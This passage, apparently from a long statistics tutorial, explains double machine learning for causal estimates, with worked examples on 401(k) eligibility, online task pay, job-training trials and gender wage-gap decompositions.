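Other extensions connect the method to related problems. *A Riesz Representer Perspective on Targeted Learning* (2026) uses the representer to make the adjustment in targeted maximum likelihood, and provides software for data collected over time and for mediation studies. *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) covers outcomes observed only for a selected part of the sample, such as loan repayment when a bank has refused some applicants. In this setting, the representer combines weights for the treatment and for selection into the sample, and the same structure supports a sensitivity analysis.

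## Retirement savings and online pay: how reliable the estimates are

A 401(k) plan is a retirement savings account that some American employers offer their staff. In a 1991 survey, households eligible for such a plan had on average $19,559 more in net financial assets than households that were not. The plans may explain only part of that gap, because eligible households also tend to have higher incomes. The economists James Poterba, Steven Venti and David Wise argued that when the plans were new, people chose jobs for the pay and other features, with little regard for whether the employer offered a 401(k). If that is right, eligibility is as good as random among households with similar incomes and jobs, and unconfoundedness holds.

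Chernozhukov and colleagues adopted this argument in their 2018 article and estimated the effect of eligibility from data on 9,915 households. They adjusted for income, age, education, family size, marital status, home ownership, whether the household had two earners, and two other kinds of pension saving. Researchers have since used the same data as a standard test case for machine-learning estimates of treatment effects.

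### The doubly robust score

The partially linear model gives every household the same effect. To let the effect vary, an analyst can instead estimate the average treatment effect, $\theta = E[Y(1) - Y(0)]$, where $Y(1)$ is a household's assets if eligible and $Y(0)$ its assets if not. The nuisance functions are the outcome regression $g(D,X)$, which now includes eligibility $D$, and the propensity score $m(X)$. The doubly robust score combines them:

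$$\psi = \Big[g(1,X) + \frac{D}{m(X)}\big(Y-g(1,X)\big)\Big] - \Big[g(0,X) + \frac{1-D}{1-m(X)}\big(Y-g(0,X)\big)\Big] - \theta.$$

The difference $g(1,X) - g(0,X)$ is the effect that the outcome model predicts for a household with characteristics $X$. The two terms with fractions correct that prediction using the model's errors. Only one of these corrections applies to each household, since $D$ is either 1 or 0.

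In an invented example, an eligible household has assets of 33,000 dollars and a 0.4 probability of being eligible. The outcome model predicts assets of 30,000 with eligibility and 22,000 without, so the predicted effect is 8,000. The prediction with eligibility was 3,000 too low. Dividing this error by 0.4 gives a correction of 7,500, because each eligible household of this type represents 2.5 households in the population. The household therefore contributes 15,500 to the average. A second household is ineligible and has assets of 6,000, predictions of 12,000 with eligibility and 7,000 without, and a 0.2 probability of being eligible. Its error of −1,000 is divided by 0.8, the probability of being ineligible, to give −1,250. Subtracting this from the predicted effect of 5,000 gives a contribution of 6,250. The DML estimate is the average of these contributions across all households, calculated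 with cross-fitted predictions. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the contributions divided by $\sqrt N$.

Single contributions are noisy, but errors in the models largely cancel in the average. For the part of the score that estimates $E[Y(1)]$, the bias is

$$E\left[(\hat g(1,X) - g(1,X))\,\frac{\hat m(X) - m(X)}{\hat m(X)}\right].$$

Suppose the outcome model's predictions are 1,000 dollars too high for some type of household, and the propensity model puts such a household's chance of eligibility at 0.5 when it is really 0.4. The correction removes 800 dollars of the error and leaves a bias of 200 dollars. If either model were correct, the bias would be zero.

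The product-rate condition is therefore simpler than for the residual-on-residual regression. It requires $\|\hat m - m\| \times \|\hat g - g\|$ to be much smaller than $N^{-1/2}$, with no term for the squared error in $\hat m$. If one model is right but the other stays wrong even as the sample grows, double robustness still ensures that the estimate approaches the truth, but the usual confidence interval may not be valid.

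The correction's weak point is its denominators, which are estimated probabilities. If the true probability is 0.10 and the model estimates 0.05, the correction for a 1,000-dollar overestimate is 2,000 dollars, which leaves a 1,000-dollar underestimate. Chernozhukov and colleagues raised estimated probabilities below 0.01 to 0.01 and lowered those above 0.99 to 0.99, so no household's error was multiplied by more than 100.

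### What the 2018 article found

The article's dollar estimates for the 401(k) data are medians over 100 random splits into five folds. The standard errors in brackets include the variation between splits.

| Learner | Average treatment effect | Partially linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 7,170 (1,398) | 8,187 (1,558) |
| Single regression tree | 7,993 (1,236) | 8,871 (1,418) |
| Random forest | 8,105 (1,299) | 9,247 (1,328) |
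| Boosted trees | 7,713 (1,177) | 9,110 (1,328) |
| Neural network | 7,788 (1,293) | 9,038 (1,355) |
| Weighted combination | 7,839 (1,148) | 9,166 (1,310) |
| Best predictor for each function | 7,753 (1,294) | 9,215 (1,312) |

Adjustment removes about 60% of the raw gap. The average effects differ across learners by at most 935 dollars, less than one standard error, so the choice of learner matters less than sampling noise in this example.

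The choice between the two columns matters slightly more. When effects vary, the partially linear model gives each type of household a weight of $m(X)(1-m(X))$, which is 0.25 for households with an even chance of eligibility and 0.09 for those with a 10% chance. Its estimates would be higher if eligibility has larger effects on households with a near-even chance. An auditor who reports the partially linear coefficient as "the average gap" could misstate that gap, because the coefficient gives the most weight to people whose group is hardest to predict.

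Eligible households choose whether to participate, and their choice probably depends in part on how keen they are to save. To estimate the effect of participating, Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore used eligibility as an instrument, meaning a variable that affects the treatment but has no other connection with the outcome once the controls are held fixed. With five folds, the estimates ranged from 8,944 to 11,764 dollars, compared with 13,102 dollars from a conventional linear model with the same instrument. The estimates apply only to households that would participate if eligible and not otherwise.

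The article's other two examples are a randomised trial of bonuses for unemployed people who found work quickly and a study of institutions and growth in 64 countries. The choice of learner did not change the conclusion in any of the three examples. Chernozhukov and colleagues noted that the theory implies this agreement, provided every learner approximates the nuisance functions well.

### Testing the method where the answer is known

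Different learners can agree on a wrong answer. In their 2026 introduction, Ahrens and colleagues therefore built artificial data with a known effect. They fitted random forests to the 401(k) data, kept the households' real characteristics, and drew new eligibility and assets from the fitted models 10,000 times. The true average effect in these data is about 6,889 dollars. They then compared the doubly robust score with two simpler ones. Regression adjustment averages $\hat g(1,X) - \hat g(0,X)$ and uses no propensity score. Inverse probability weighting uses only the propensity score, dividing each household's assets by the estimated probability of its actual eligibility status.

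| Estimator | Cross-fitting | Bias (dollars) | Standard deviation (dollars) | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly robust score (DML) | Yes | 47 | 627 | 94.5% |
| Doubly robust score | No | 142 | 619 | 91.1% |
| Regression adjustment | Yes | 595 | 606 | 83.4% |
| Regression adjustment | No | 644 | 605 | 81.5% |
| Probability weighting | Yes | 756 | 842 | 85.1% |
| Probability weighting | No | 747 | 837 | 85.3% |

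Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true effect. Cross-fitting barely helps the two simpler scores, because their problem is regularization bias. The bias of regression adjustment is about as large as its standard deviation, and an interval that far off-centre has coverage of only about 83%. Even that figure is optimistic, because Ahrens and colleagues based the simpler estimators' intervals on the true spread of the estimates, which they could measure across 10,000 repetitions but which is unknown in a real study.

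With the doubly robust score, the main problem with omitting cross-fitting is that the standard errors are too small. The bias of $142 is small next to a standard deviation of $619, and confidence intervals based on the true standard deviation instead of the estimated one would have had 94.5% coverage. The estimate probably looks more precise than it is because a forest's errors are too small on the households it was trained on.

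This test is favourable because random forests both generated the data and estimated the nuisance functions. It isolates what the score and cross-fitting contribute when the learner suits the problem.

Omitting cross-fitting can do far more harm than this. Ahrens and colleagues also simulated 1,000 observations with 200 instruments, only six of which influenced the treatment. The true effect was zero. Each estimator predicts the treatment from the instruments and uses the prediction $r(Z)$ in the same Neyman-orthogonal score, $(Y - \theta D)\,r(Z)$, so any difference between the estimators must come from the prediction step.

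| Prediction of the treatment | Cross-fitting | Bias | Standard deviation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True function | Not needed | −0.008 | 0.077 | 95.7% |
| Linear regression | No | 0.323 | 0.045 | 0% |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.374 | 0.037 | 0% |
| Linear regression | Yes | −0.033 | 0.173 | 93.8% |
| Boosted trees | Yes | −0.020 | 0.108 | 95.9% |

Without cross-fitting, none of the 1,000 intervals contained zero. With 200 variables, the prediction model fits part of each observation's own noise, and that noise links the treatment to the outcome even when there is no effect. The instruments should have removed this noise, but overfitting reintroduces it. The results also look deceptively precise, with a smaller standard deviation than an analyst could get by knowing the true function.

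Cross-fitting restored coverage for both learners, though the boosted trees gave a much tighter estimate than linear regression.

### When learners disagree

In 2020 Arindrajit Dube and co-authors used DML to measure how much market power recruiters have on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where they post small paid tasks. Recruiters have a lot of market power if they can cut the reward for a task and still fill it about as quickly, because workers have few better options. The target parameter is the coefficient on the log of the reward in a partially linear model for the log of the time a task takes to fill. A value of −0.05 means that 10% more pay shortens the wait by about 0.5%.

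Harder tasks pay more and may also fill more slowly, which complicates the estimate, and much of the information about difficulty is in the written description. Ahrens and colleagues reanalysed 258,352 postings, using the language model DeBERTa to turn the text into numbers and adding the hand-made controls from the original study. They tried twelve learners, with three folds and five repetitions, and kept each recruiter's postings in one fold. The table gives the coefficients and the share of variation in waiting time and pay that each learner predicted in held-out data.

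| Learner | Estimate | Standard error | Waiting time predicted | Pay predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.755 | 2.390 | 6% | 28% |
| Lasso | −0.008 | 1.355 | 15% | 33% |
| Ridge regression | 0.637 | 3.023 | 6% | 28% |
| Random forests (three settings) | −0.194 to −0.181 | 0.134 to 0.141 | 12% | 48% |
| Boosted trees (three settings) | −0.061 to −0.040 | 0.022 to 0.034 | 85% to 86% | 74% to 75% |
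| Neural networks (three designs) | −3.929 to 2.081 | 1.872 to 3.233 | 1% to 4% | 3% to 22% |

Taken literally, the neural-network estimates of the effect of 10% more pay range from a 31% shorter wait to a 22% longer one, but their standard errors are so large that an analyst would notice something was wrong. The random-forest estimates are more troubling because they are stable across settings and have moderate standard errors, yet are three to five times as large as the boosted-tree estimates. Even the boosted trees give a coefficient significant at the 5% level in only one of their three settings, which differ mainly in how many postings each branch of a tree must contain.

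These learners differ clearly in prediction accuracy. Ahrens and colleagues also applied Jing Lei's 2020 test of whether each learner's prediction error could be the lowest in the set. At the threshold they chose, the test ruled out all but the same two boosted-tree settings for both waiting time and pay.

Stacking avoids having to pick one learner. The analyst regresses the actual outcome on all the learners' cross-fitted predictions, using non-negative weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average as the prediction. A separate regression does the same for the treatment. Here, boosted trees received about 99% of the weight for waiting time and 98% for pay. The stacked estimate was −0.054 (standard error 0.020). Choosing the best learner for each function gave −0.060, and averaging the learners that passed Lei's test gave −0.059. Workers therefore respond very little to pay, which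 agrees with the original study's conclusion that recruiters have considerable market power.

Almost any learner can easily handle the nine household characteristics in the 401(k) data, but the long text descriptions in the postings are harder. An analyst who had tried only a random forest on the postings would have seen nothing in the estimate itself to suggest a problem.

### Recommended practice

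Ahrens and colleagues advise trying a varied set of learners, including plain linear or logistic regression, and treating large disagreements among them as a warning. The best learner for the outcome may not be the best for the treatment, so the analyst should evaluate each function separately. They also ask researchers to publish the candidate learners, the settings and the prediction diagnostics along with the result. In an audit, selecting learners by prediction error before looking at the disparity also leaves the auditor less room to pick the one that gives a convenient answer.

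Five or ten folds work well in many settings, and small samples may need more, but there is no universal rule. In the 2018 article, using five folds instead of two gave smaller standard errors for the 401(k) data but larger ones for most learners in the 64-country study.

Repeating the random split matters most when data are scarce. In another example, Ahrens and colleagues estimated how a hospital admission affects a household's own medical spending. One estimate relied on 176 hospitalised households and 228 others. Five different splits gave effects between 3,204 and 3,486 dollars, a range equal to about 30% of the standard error. This was too small to change the conclusion, but an analyst who used only one split could not have known that. Besides the median, they recommend making the results from every split available. If the estimates vary a lot, the cause may be poor overlap, extreme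 values or an unstable learner, and taking the median does not fix these problems.

### Can the data confirm the rate condition?

Good predictions do not prove that the rate condition holds, because prediction error also includes noise. For an outcome model $\hat g$ applied to new data,

$$E[(Y-\hat g)^2] = E[(Y-g)^2] + E[(\hat g-g)^2].$$

Cross-fitting estimates the left-hand side. The rate condition concerns only the last term, the distance between the fitted function and the true one, and we cannot tell from the data how much of the total is that distance and how much is pure noise. In the online-pay study, the stacked model predicted 87% of the variation in waiting time. With 258,352 postings, the benchmark $N^{-1/4}$ is about 0.044 standard deviations, or 0.2% of the variance. The model meets that benchmark only if almost all of the unexplained 13% is noise, which is possible but cannot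 be determined from a prediction score.

The data can, however, show that a learner has failed. The noise term is the same for every learner, so subtracting one learner's prediction error from another's cancels it. The lasso predicted 15% of the variation in waiting time, 72 percentage points less than the stacked model, so its typical distance from the true function is at least $\sqrt{0.72}$, or 0.85 standard deviations, about nineteen times the benchmark. By the same calculation, the best single learner is at least 0.08 standard deviations from the true function. It is harder to judge whether that is too far, because postings from one recruiter are not independent, so the relevant sample size is smaller than 258,352. The bias also depends on whether the two models make errors on the same postings.

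Going further requires assumptions about the functions. If nearly every posting is unique, a real pattern that changes from one posting to the next can't be distinguished from noise. The analyst can rule out such patterns by assuming that the function is smooth or that few variables matter, but has to defend that assumption on grounds other than the data.

Some recent methods need weaker assumptions. Ahrens and colleagues describe a 2025 proposal by Lars van der Laan, Alex Luedtke and Marco Carone, who adjust the fitted functions to satisfy properties that the true ones must have. For example, no rescaling of a correct prediction could make it more accurate. For a broad class of target parameters, the DML estimate is then approximately normal even if only one nuisance function is estimated at the usual rate. This still requires one good model, and analysts still cannot confirm from the data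 that they have one. Analysts can also adapt methods developed for hidden confounding to assess how far an estimate would move if the learner had missed part of the function.

### A comparison with 37 randomised trials

Everything so far has assumed unconfoundedness. Randomised trials do not need that assumption, so comparing the procedure's estimates with trial results tests the whole procedure. Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026), in *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, made this comparison for 37 trials of American job-training and employment programmes conducted between 2000 and 2019.

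Observational methods had performed poorly in earlier comparisons with trials. In 1986, Robert LaLonde found that adjusted comparisons of trainees with people in national surveys did not reliably reproduce a trial's result. The comparison group in the main data set for that line of research came from only 15,992 adults. Chetty and colleagues instead linked records on 105,216 trainees to income tax data covering 327 million adults over 27 years, with detailed histories of work and residence.

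Their estimator is DML. Boosted trees, trained on people who did not enrol, predict what each trainee would have earned without the programme. A second model predicts enrolment, and an orthogonal score combines the two. Since the aim is to learn the effect on people who enrolled, the analyst needs only the outcome regression without training, $g(0,X)$. The standard score for this target parameter is

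$$\psi = \frac{1}{p}\left[D\,(Y-g(0,X)) - \frac{m(X)}{1-m(X)}(1-D)(Y-g(0,X)) - D\,\theta\right],$$

where $p$ is the share of people who enrolled. The first term compares trainees' actual earnings with the predictions. The next subtracts the model's errors among non-trainees, with the most weight on those who most resemble trainees.

The estimates came close to the trials' results. Their root mean squared error was comparable to that of the trials and 60% lower than that of the simpler parametric estimators in earlier research. Chetty and colleagues attribute the improvement to larger samples and richer records, which made flexible models feasible, so the improvement is not due to DML alone.

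They assume that unconfoundedness may fail, since tax records do not show motivation, and use the trials to estimate how large the resulting bias tends to be. In an invented example, the differences between the DML and trial estimates have a standard deviation of 1,000 dollars, and sampling error in the two estimates would alone produce a standard deviation of 800. The bias then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1000^2-800^2} = 600$. For a new programme with no trial and a DML standard error of 300, a standard error that also accounts for this bias is $\sqrt{300^2+600^2}$, or about 670.

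This widened interval improves on one that assumes no hidden confounding, and it is useful because fewer than 1% of the roughly 5,000 training programmes in the United States have had a randomised trial. But the interval depends on the untested programmes resembling the tested ones. Chetty also has an interest in the method's success, since the paper discloses that he leads Opportunity Capital, an organisation that builds on the method to invest in training programmes.

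The estimated bias applies to job training, where years of past earnings strongly predict future earnings. An auditor cannot use it to predict the bias in lending or child welfare. To measure the bias in lending, a lender would have to approve some applicants at random and compare their repayment with the DML estimate.

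## The gender wage gap: what to control for

In studies of unequal pay, group membership takes the place of the treatment. The outcome $Y$ is the logarithm of a person's wage, $D$ is 1 for women and 0 for men, and $X$ contains characteristics such as education, experience and occupation. In the partially linear model, $\theta$ is the adjusted wage gap between women and men. Employers set these wages, but the calculation would be the same if an algorithm did.

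The size of the gap depends on what the auditor puts in $X$. Hünermund, Louw and Caspi (2021) tested this in *Double Machine Learning and Automated Model Selection* with the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American households. Francine Blau and Lawrence Kahn had used the same data in 2017 to estimate the gap in six years between 1981 and 2011, with 50 controls that included education, experience, occupation, industry and union membership. They left out marital status and number of children because both probably depend on women's decisions about work. Hünermund and colleagues repeated the ordinary regression, ran DML with the same controls and their pairwise interactions, and then added marital status.

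| Adjusted gap in log wages | 1981 | 1990 | 1999 | 2007 | 2009 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | −0.249 | −0.137 | −0.158 | −0.168 | −0.157 | −0.145 |
| DML | −0.268 | −0.139 | −0.158 | −0.164 | −0.157 | −0.136 |
| DML with marital status | −0.270 | −0.154 | −0.173 | −0.190 | −0.179 | −0.163 |

A gap of −0.145 log points means women earned $1 - e^{-0.145}$, or 13.5%, less than similar men. The DML estimate for 2011 is 12.7%, so the flexible model made little difference. Adding marital status raised the estimate to 15.0%. Over the six years, the percentage gaps with marital status are on average 10.6% larger than those from ordinary regression.

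Adding marital status widened the DML gap in all six years, though no single year's change is large compared with the standard errors of about 0.02. Both estimates for a given year come from the same people, so the difference between them is more precise than either estimate alone.

### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Whether an auditor should adjust for marital status depends on its causes and effects. The arrows below point from cause to effect.

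| Role of the control | Example | Result of adjusting for it |
|---|---|---|
| Confounder | training ← experience → pay | Removes bias |
| Mediator | sex → occupation → pay | Removes the part of the gap that runs through occupation |
| Collider | sex → promotion ← drive → pay | Creates an association that has no causal basis |

Experience is a confounder in a study of training and pay if experienced workers both train more and earn more. Education and occupation cannot confound sex and pay in this way, because very little influences a person's sex, but they may be mediators. Adjusting for a mediator changes the target parameter from the total effect to the direct effect, the part that does not run through the mediator.

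Promotion is a collider in the following invented company. A third of the men and a third of the women have high drive, a third of each have medium drive, and a third have low drive, but nobody records it. Pay depends only on drive, at 40, 30 or 20 dollars an hour, so both sexes average 30 dollars. The company promotes men with high or medium drive, but only women with high drive. Promoted men therefore average 35 dollars and promoted women 40, while the other men average 20 and the other women 25. Although the company discriminates against women in promotion, an auditor who adjusts for promotion finds that women earn 5 dollars an hour more than men with the same promotion status.

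If promotion also brings a raise of 6 dollars, it is a mediator as well as a collider. Men then average 34 dollars and women 32, so the promotion policy costs women 2 dollars on average. After adjusting for promotion, women still come out 5 dollars ahead. The true direct effect of sex on pay is zero, but the auditor cannot recover it, whether or not they control for promotion, because drive is missing from the records. Hünermund and colleagues call such a variable a confounded mediator.

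A bad control is a variable that creates bias or changes the quantity under study when an analyst adjusts for it. Hünermund and colleagues tested how much bad controls distort estimates in simulations with 1,000 people, a true effect of 1 and 100 possible controls, only some of which were related to the treatment and outcome. They used a version of DML in which one lasso selects the controls that predict the outcome, another selects those that predict the treatment, and an ordinary regression includes every variable either lasso selected.

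| Bias by type of relevant control | 1 relevant control | 10 relevant controls | 50 relevant controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounders | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Colliders that affect neither treatment nor outcome | −0.054 | −0.120 | −0.134 |
| Confounded mediators (bias in the direct effect) | −0.134 | −0.534 | −0.728 |

In these simulations, one bad control in a hundred shifted the estimate by 5% or 13%. Part of DML's advantage is that it selects variables that predict the treatment, which an ordinary lasso on the outcome tends to miss, but here this leads it to select more bad controls. With ten colliders, DML typically selected all ten and the ordinary lasso five, and both had a bias of −0.12. The bad controls were strongly related to the treatment, so a weakly related one would bias the estimate less.

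The colliders in the middle row follow the pattern treatment ← hidden factor → control ← another hidden factor → outcome. Such a control can precede the treatment, so using only pre-treatment characteristics doesn't rule out bad controls. Hünermund and colleagues conclude that every control needs its own justification, which is hard to provide for hundreds of variables. They still recommend DML for finding the right functional form once the analyst has chosen a small set of controls on other grounds.

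Hünermund and colleagues consider it plausible that marital status is a confounded mediator in the wage data, since unrecorded traits may influence both marriage and pay. The wider gap after adding marital status fits that explanation but does not prove it. The survey lists men as household heads by default, and they inferred a woman's marital status from whether it lists her as the head's "legally married wife". If the variable is zero for every man, adding it also changes the comparison, because the coefficient on sex then compares women who are not wives with all men, married or single. The same objection applies to the original 50 controls. Unrecorded traits probably influence both occupation and pay, so the benchmark regression may not measure a direct effect either.

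### How the gap varies among women

An average wage gap can be accurate for only a few of the women it covers. In *Closing the U.S. gender wage gap requires understanding its heterogeneity*, Bach, Chernozhukov and Spindler (2018) estimated a separate gap for each woman in a sample of 642,229 people from the 2016 American Community Survey. The sample included only people aged 25 to 65 who worked full time all year.

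Bach and colleagues model the gap for a woman with characteristics $x$ as $\beta_0 + x^\top\beta$, where $\beta_0$ is the gap for a baseline type of woman and $\beta$ holds the adjustments for marriage, children, race, occupation and so on. With all pairwise interactions, they had 2,068 variables for people without a degree and 4,382 for graduates, and they used the same two-lasso selection as in the simulations above.

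| | High school or less | Bachelor's degree or more |
|---|---|---|
| People in the sample | 354,134 | 288,095 |
| Average gap from a conventional decomposition | 17% | 14% |
| Median of the individual gaps | 21% | 9% |
| Women who earned significantly less than similar men | 90% | 40% |

About 4% of the female graduates earned significantly more than similar men. In both education groups, the gap was 9 to 12 percentage points larger for married women living with their husbands than for women who had never married, and about 5 points larger for women with children at home. The gap was smaller for women of other races than for White women.

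These comparisons are between women and men with the same characteristics, so a larger gap among married people could mean that married women earn less than single women, that married men earn more than single men, or both. Restricting the sample to people who work full time all year also raises the collider problem again, because working full time all year depends on sex, having children and earning potential. Among graduates, the gap was 2 points smaller for mothers of children aged four or under than for women without children. One possible reason is that mothers with high earning potential are more likely to stay in full-time work while their children are young.

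The 2018 preprint says the gap "was driven primarily by" marital status and the other characteristics. The abstract of the later journal version says the gap "varied primarily by" them, a wording that fits the evidence better. The Royal Statistical Society published that abstract with a webinar announcement.

Differences of this kind also take a lot of data to detect. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) uses the method on a different 2015 survey to estimate the average gap and 11 interactions. When the confidence intervals allow for testing all 12 estimates at once, only the interval for the average gap excludes zero.

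### Explained and unexplained parts

Economists often split a pay gap into a part explained by differences in characteristics and an unexplained part. This method is called the Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, after the demographer who introduced the idea in 1955 and the two economists who developed it with regression in 1973. It requires a reference pay scale, which would apply to everyone if employers valued the same characteristics equally in men and women.

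Consider an invented company with 100 men and 100 women:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Technicians | 80 | 30 |
| Clerks | 20 | 70 |
| Hourly pay of technicians (dollars) | 30 | 27 |
| Hourly pay of clerks (dollars) | 20 | 22 |
| Average hourly pay (dollars) | 28.00 | 23.50 |

The gap is 4.50 dollars. If the company paid women on the men's scale, women would average $0.3 \times 30 + 0.7 \times 20 = 23$ dollars. The explained part is then 28 − 23 = 5 dollars and the unexplained part is 23 − 23.50 = −0.50, so women earn slightly more than the men's scale would give them. If the company instead paid men on the women's scale, men would average 26 dollars. The explained part is then 2.50 dollars and the unexplained part is 2 dollars, which disadvantages women.

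Both calculations are correct. Women earn 3 dollars less than men as technicians and 2 dollars more as clerks. Using the men's scale averages these differences over women's jobs, which are mostly clerical, while using the women's scale averages them over men's jobs, which are mostly technical. The unexplained part can change sign only if the pay difference favours men in some jobs and women in others.

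In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) found cases in hospital data where changing the reference group reversed the sign of the explained gap. Among intensive-care patients with moderately raised heart rates, men's death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher than women's. With women as the reference, differences in heart rate, blood pressure and other measurements at admission explained 2.1 points of this gap. With men as the reference, they explained −0.7 points, so the differences appeared to favour men. Only the 2.1-point estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero.

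Quintero and colleagues repeated the exercise on 139 subsets of the patients with five prediction models. At least one component changed sign in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with TabPFN, a large pretrained model. The reversals were significant at the 5% level in only 2 and 19 subsets, respectively. These estimates are direct averages of the models' predictions, without an orthogonal correction, so regularization bias may have caused some of the extra reversals in the flexible models. They also examined US labour-force data, where reversals were rare. They advise reporting the decomposition with both references.

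### The orthogonal score

With men's pay as the reference, the decomposition is

$$E[Y \mid D=0] - E[Y \mid D=1] = \underbrace{E[Y \mid D=0] - E[g(0,X) \mid D=1]}_{\text{explained}} + \underbrace{E[g(0,X) \mid D=1] - E[Y \mid D=1]}_{\text{unexplained}},$$

where $g(0,X)$ is the average pay of men with characteristics $X$. The orthogonal score for the unexplained part is the earlier score for the effect of job training on trainees, with the sign reversed. Its correction weights the model's error for each man by $m(X)/(1-m(X))$, the number of women per man with the same characteristics.

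Suppose a model shrinks its predictions and puts male clerks' pay at 21 dollars instead of 20. Without the correction, the 70 women clerks seem underpaid by an extra dollar each, which moves the unexplained part from −0.50 to +0.20 and reverses the conclusion. The correction uses the 20 male clerks, who each earned 1 dollar less than predicted. It gives each of them a weight of 70/20 = 3.5, so it subtracts 70 dollars in total, or 0.70 per woman when averaged over all the women, and the estimate returns to −0.50.

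An analyst can also choose a reference between the two scales. Flachaire and Picard (2025), in *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions*, showed that the main proposals all weight men's pay by $w(X)$ and women's pay by $1-w(X)$. In 1988 David Neumark proposed weighting each group's pay by its share of the workers in a job, which makes the reference the average pay of everyone in that job.

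| Reference in the example | Explained (dollars) | Unexplained (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Men's pay | 5.00 | −0.50 |
| Women's pay | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| Halfway between | 3.75 | 0.75 |
| Average pay in each job | 3.81 | 0.69 |

The references reflect different views of the labour market. Men's pay is the right scale if employers underpay women and treat men neutrally, and women's pay is right if employers overpay men and treat women neutrally. Neumark's reference allows for both underpayment and overpayment. Flachaire and Picard point out that it becomes less convincing when there are many characteristics, because it treats each combination of them as a separate labour market that workers cannot leave.

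The choice also determines which score is orthogonal. For a fixed weight, such as 0, 1 or one half, the analyst needs separate pay models for men and women. Neumark's weights are themselves a nuisance function, which makes that score non-orthogonal. The right one uses $\ell(X)$, the average pay of men and women together. With $p$ as the share of women, the unexplained part is then

$$\delta_{\text{pooled}} = -\frac{E[(D-m(X))(Y-\ell(X))]}{p(1-p)}.$$

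In simulations with the wrong score, Flachaire and Picard found that as the sample grew, the bias shrank more slowly than the confidence intervals, so coverage fell.

The numerator is the one from the residual-on-residual regression. That regression divides by the average squared treatment residual instead of $p(1-p)$, which gives a gap of 0.92 dollars in the example, different from every figure in the table. The two are related by

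$$\delta_{\text{pooled}} = (1-R^2)\,\delta_{\text{res}},$$

where $\delta_{\text{res}}$ is the gap from the residual regression and $R^2$ is the share of the variation in sex that the characteristics predict. An auditor who used hair length as a control would raise $R^2$ and push the pooled figure towards zero, although hair length has nothing to do with pay. If women earned 2 dollars less in every job, an $R^2$ of 0.9 would reduce the unexplained part to 20 cents. Flachaire and Picard therefore recommend reporting $R^2$ with this reference.

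### When women and men hold different jobs

Detailed data make overlap harder to achieve. Flachaire and Picard cite a study of 1.7 million Swiss employees in which Anthony Strittmatter and Conny Wunsch matched women with men on the ten variables that best explained men's wages. In the private sector, 55% of women had no comparable man.

When some women have no comparable men in the data, an analyst can extrapolate from the men who are available, which relies on the assumed shape of the pay model, or drop those women, which changes the population under study. Strittmatter and Wunsch found that the results depended on how they handled these women.

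Neumark's reference avoids dividing by small probabilities, so the estimate stays stable. But in a job that only women hold, the average pay is the women's own pay, so the job adds nothing to the unexplained gap, however little it pays. An employer with completely segregated jobs would have an unexplained gap of zero, and the auditor would need to compare pay across jobs to find a problem.

### Is sex or race a treatment?

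An effect of sex on pay would be the difference between what a person earns and what the same person would earn if their sex were different. Yu and Elwert (2024), in *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities*, note that it is hard to define an intervention that would change someone's race or gender, so such an effect may not be well defined. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu go further and argue that race and sex are social categories, and that schooling, neighbourhood and how other people treat someone are part of what membership means. On their view, a causal diagram misdescribes race if it shows these as separate effects of race that an analyst could hold fixed while changing race alone.

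One reply is to study a narrower effect, such as that of changing the name on a job application, which is well defined regardless of what race or sex is.

The other reply is to give up the causal claim. Chernozhukov and colleagues noted in their 2018 article that without unconfoundedness the same formulas measure an association. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* accordingly calls the coefficient on sex an "average predictive effect". Flachaire and Picard use potential outcomes notation but say explicitly that the group is not a treatment. The estimator, the standard error and the conditions on the nuisance functions stay the same.

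An auditor who reads the gap as an association no longer has a standard for choosing controls. The bias from marital status is an error only if the auditor is estimating a causal quantity. As associations, the 2011 gaps of −0.136 and −0.163 are both legitimate estimates. The first is the gap among people with the same job characteristics, and the second is the gap among people who also have the same recorded marital status. An employer and a claimant could each choose the controls that suit them, and DML could not settle the disagreement.

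The auditor also can't conclude that an employer paid a woman less because of her sex, or predict how much the gap would shrink if the employer changed its policy. In the promotion example, the 5-dollar advantage for women is a correct association among people at the same level, but it would mislead anyone who used it to judge the company.

### Causal questions about things that can change

An auditor can avoid the problem by keeping the group as a description and asking a causal question about something that an institution controls, such as promotion or medical treatment. Jackson, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation Strategies for Causal Decomposition Analysis with Allowability Specifications*, used this approach to ask how much of a disparity would remain if two groups received the same treatment. They require the analyst to sort the characteristics by fairness as well as by causal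 role:

- Outcome-allowable characteristics are fair reasons for outcomes to differ, so the analyst adjusts for them when measuring the disparity.
- Intervention-allowable characteristics are fair grounds for giving people different treatment.
- Non-allowable characteristics are not fair reasons for either, but the analyst may still need them to estimate the treatment's effect without confounding.

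An ordinary regression cannot separate these roles. If the auditor includes neighbourhood deprivation to remove confounding, the regression also removes deprivation's contribution from the disparity, as though it were a fair reason for worse health.

Jackson and colleagues studied 25,287 patients with high blood pressure in the Johns Hopkins health system. They treated age and sex as outcome-allowable, and clinical measures such as current blood pressure and diabetes as intervention-allowable. Insurance, neighbourhood deprivation and the number of earlier visits were non-allowable. About six months after a visit, 53% of Black patients and 48% of White patients still had uncontrolled blood pressure, a disparity of 5.5 percentage points before rounding. Doctors had started or increased medication less often for Black patients, by 1.9 percentage points. Using conventional regression and weighting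 models, the researchers estimated that equalising this treatment would barely reduce the disparity. They attribute this result to the small difference in treatment.

Yu and Elwert criticise this kind of equalisation because it combines two changes. Giving one group treatment at random, at the other group's rate, changes how many people receive it and also breaks any link between who receives it and who benefits. Their decomposition separates the two. Let $D$ now be a treatment such as graduating from college, $\tau$ its effect on a person, and $E_a$ and $E_b$ averages in the advantaged and disadvantaged groups. Then

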